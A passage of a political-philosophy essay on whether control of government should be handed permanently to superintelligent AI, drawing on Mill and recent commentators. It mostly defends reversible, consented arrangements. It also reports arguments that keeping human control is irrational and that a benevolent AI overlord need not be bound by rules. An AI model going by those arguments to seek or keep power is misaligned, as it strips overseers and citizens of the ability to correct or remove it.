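According to Mills, some people argue that once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, keeping control would be irrational or even unethical. They point to self-driving cars, where the evidence is strong. Krook cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. A reader commenting on the post *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* goes further and asks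 why anyone would bind a benevolent, superintelligent overlord with rules, since every rule gives the wrong result in some cases.

Driving is a favourable example for handing decisions to AI because nearly everyone wants to arrive uninjured. But people who agree on all the facts about a budget may still disagree about whether to spend the next billion on pensioners or schoolchildren. Even if a system predicted the effects of each choice perfectly, there might be no correct answer for it to find. Castro reports that even Dario Amodei, whose views the critics were attacking, compared the question with old arguments about whether efficiency justifies autocracy.

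Mill imagined a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" and objected to what would become of the ruler's subjects. The Cosmos Institute's essay argues that if an AI knows people's interests better than they do, Mill's argument that people know their own interests best is weaker, but his argument that people develop by choosing is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on their choosing well.

That reply is open to challenge, because a utilitarian has to weigh people's development against everything else, and Mill had little evidence that despotism ruins a people. If an AI system would save a million lives a year, and most citizens spent only an hour or two a year on politics before the handover, the lives saved might outweigh the loss to their development.

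Better government is a reason to use an AI system, but not in itself a reason to make its power permanent. If the system governs well, people can choose to keep it each year. Permanence would stop them from foolishly dismissing it after one bad winter, but it would also stop them from dismissing a system that had gone wrong. An AI ruler that educated its people well would also find it hard to keep them obedient. Mill grants that a despot may educate his people, but he expects any real education to make them "claim to have the control of their own actions."

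### When refusing is also final

The man of forty can turn down a buyer today and sell himself next year, but a society that refused AI control might not get a second chance, because a rival state that accepted it might conquer them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that handing control to AI is deeply unwanted, but that every alternative he knows of is either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI. The person at the AI company whom Teslo quotes most feared that everyone might die, and thought rule by AI would be much better than that.

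In most cases, one can fairly reply that a refusal with permanent results still leaves people in charge of what they do next. A state that turned down an AI system and fell behind its neighbours would be poorer, but its parliament could still decide how to respond. Also, a temporary danger justifies only a temporary transfer of power. Mill accepted temporary dictators on those terms. As Chiu and Taylor read him, he accepted other despots only while they prepared their subjects to do without them. An AI system that held emergency powers for two years and trained officials to replace it could meet the same conditions if people were able to stop it.

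The reply fails if the only alternatives are permanent rule by AI and extinction. Extinction would also end self-government, so the purposive argument gives no reason to prefer refusing the handover. A freedom-maximizer would choose the handover, and most people probably would too. The dispute would then be over whether those were the only alternatives. Mowshowitz himself names another, and anyone who wants permanent power for an AI system has a motive to overlook it.

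### People who never agreed

Many objections to a handover have nothing to do with slavery. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, says of the race to build AI that could replace people: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says a handover is extremely unpopular with the public and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people working on AI safety support one.

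This objection does not depend on any of the four readings. Someone who opposed the handover did not agree to it, so nobody has to show that his choice was defective or that his use of freedom was self-defeating.

A referendum would answer Lovely's complaint that nobody has voted. But if the handover were permanent, the losing side and people born later could never reverse it, as with the 60 to 40 vote for a despot. If the system governed the whole world, even a unanimous vote in a country of 50 million people would not give that country the right to decide for the other 8 billion.

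Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, gives a related reason that applies even to people who voted yes. He discusses an argument for replacing ordinary parliaments with separate legislatures that each deal with a single issue. He thinks that argument, if it worked, would also support letting advanced AI make the decisions. He objects that it overlooks authorization, because a society is autonomous only if it authorizes certain decisions itself. Voters in 2030 could hardly have considered the budget for 2070, which makes it doubtful that one vote could authorize everything the system does afterwards, as a supporter of the handover might claim.

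Lack of consent can also count against refusing a handover. If a majority rejects an AI system that would have cured a disease, the patients who voted for it have a serious complaint, because they are bound by a decision they opposed and some of them will die of the disease. The survivors can at least call for another vote, which opponents of a permanent handover could not do.
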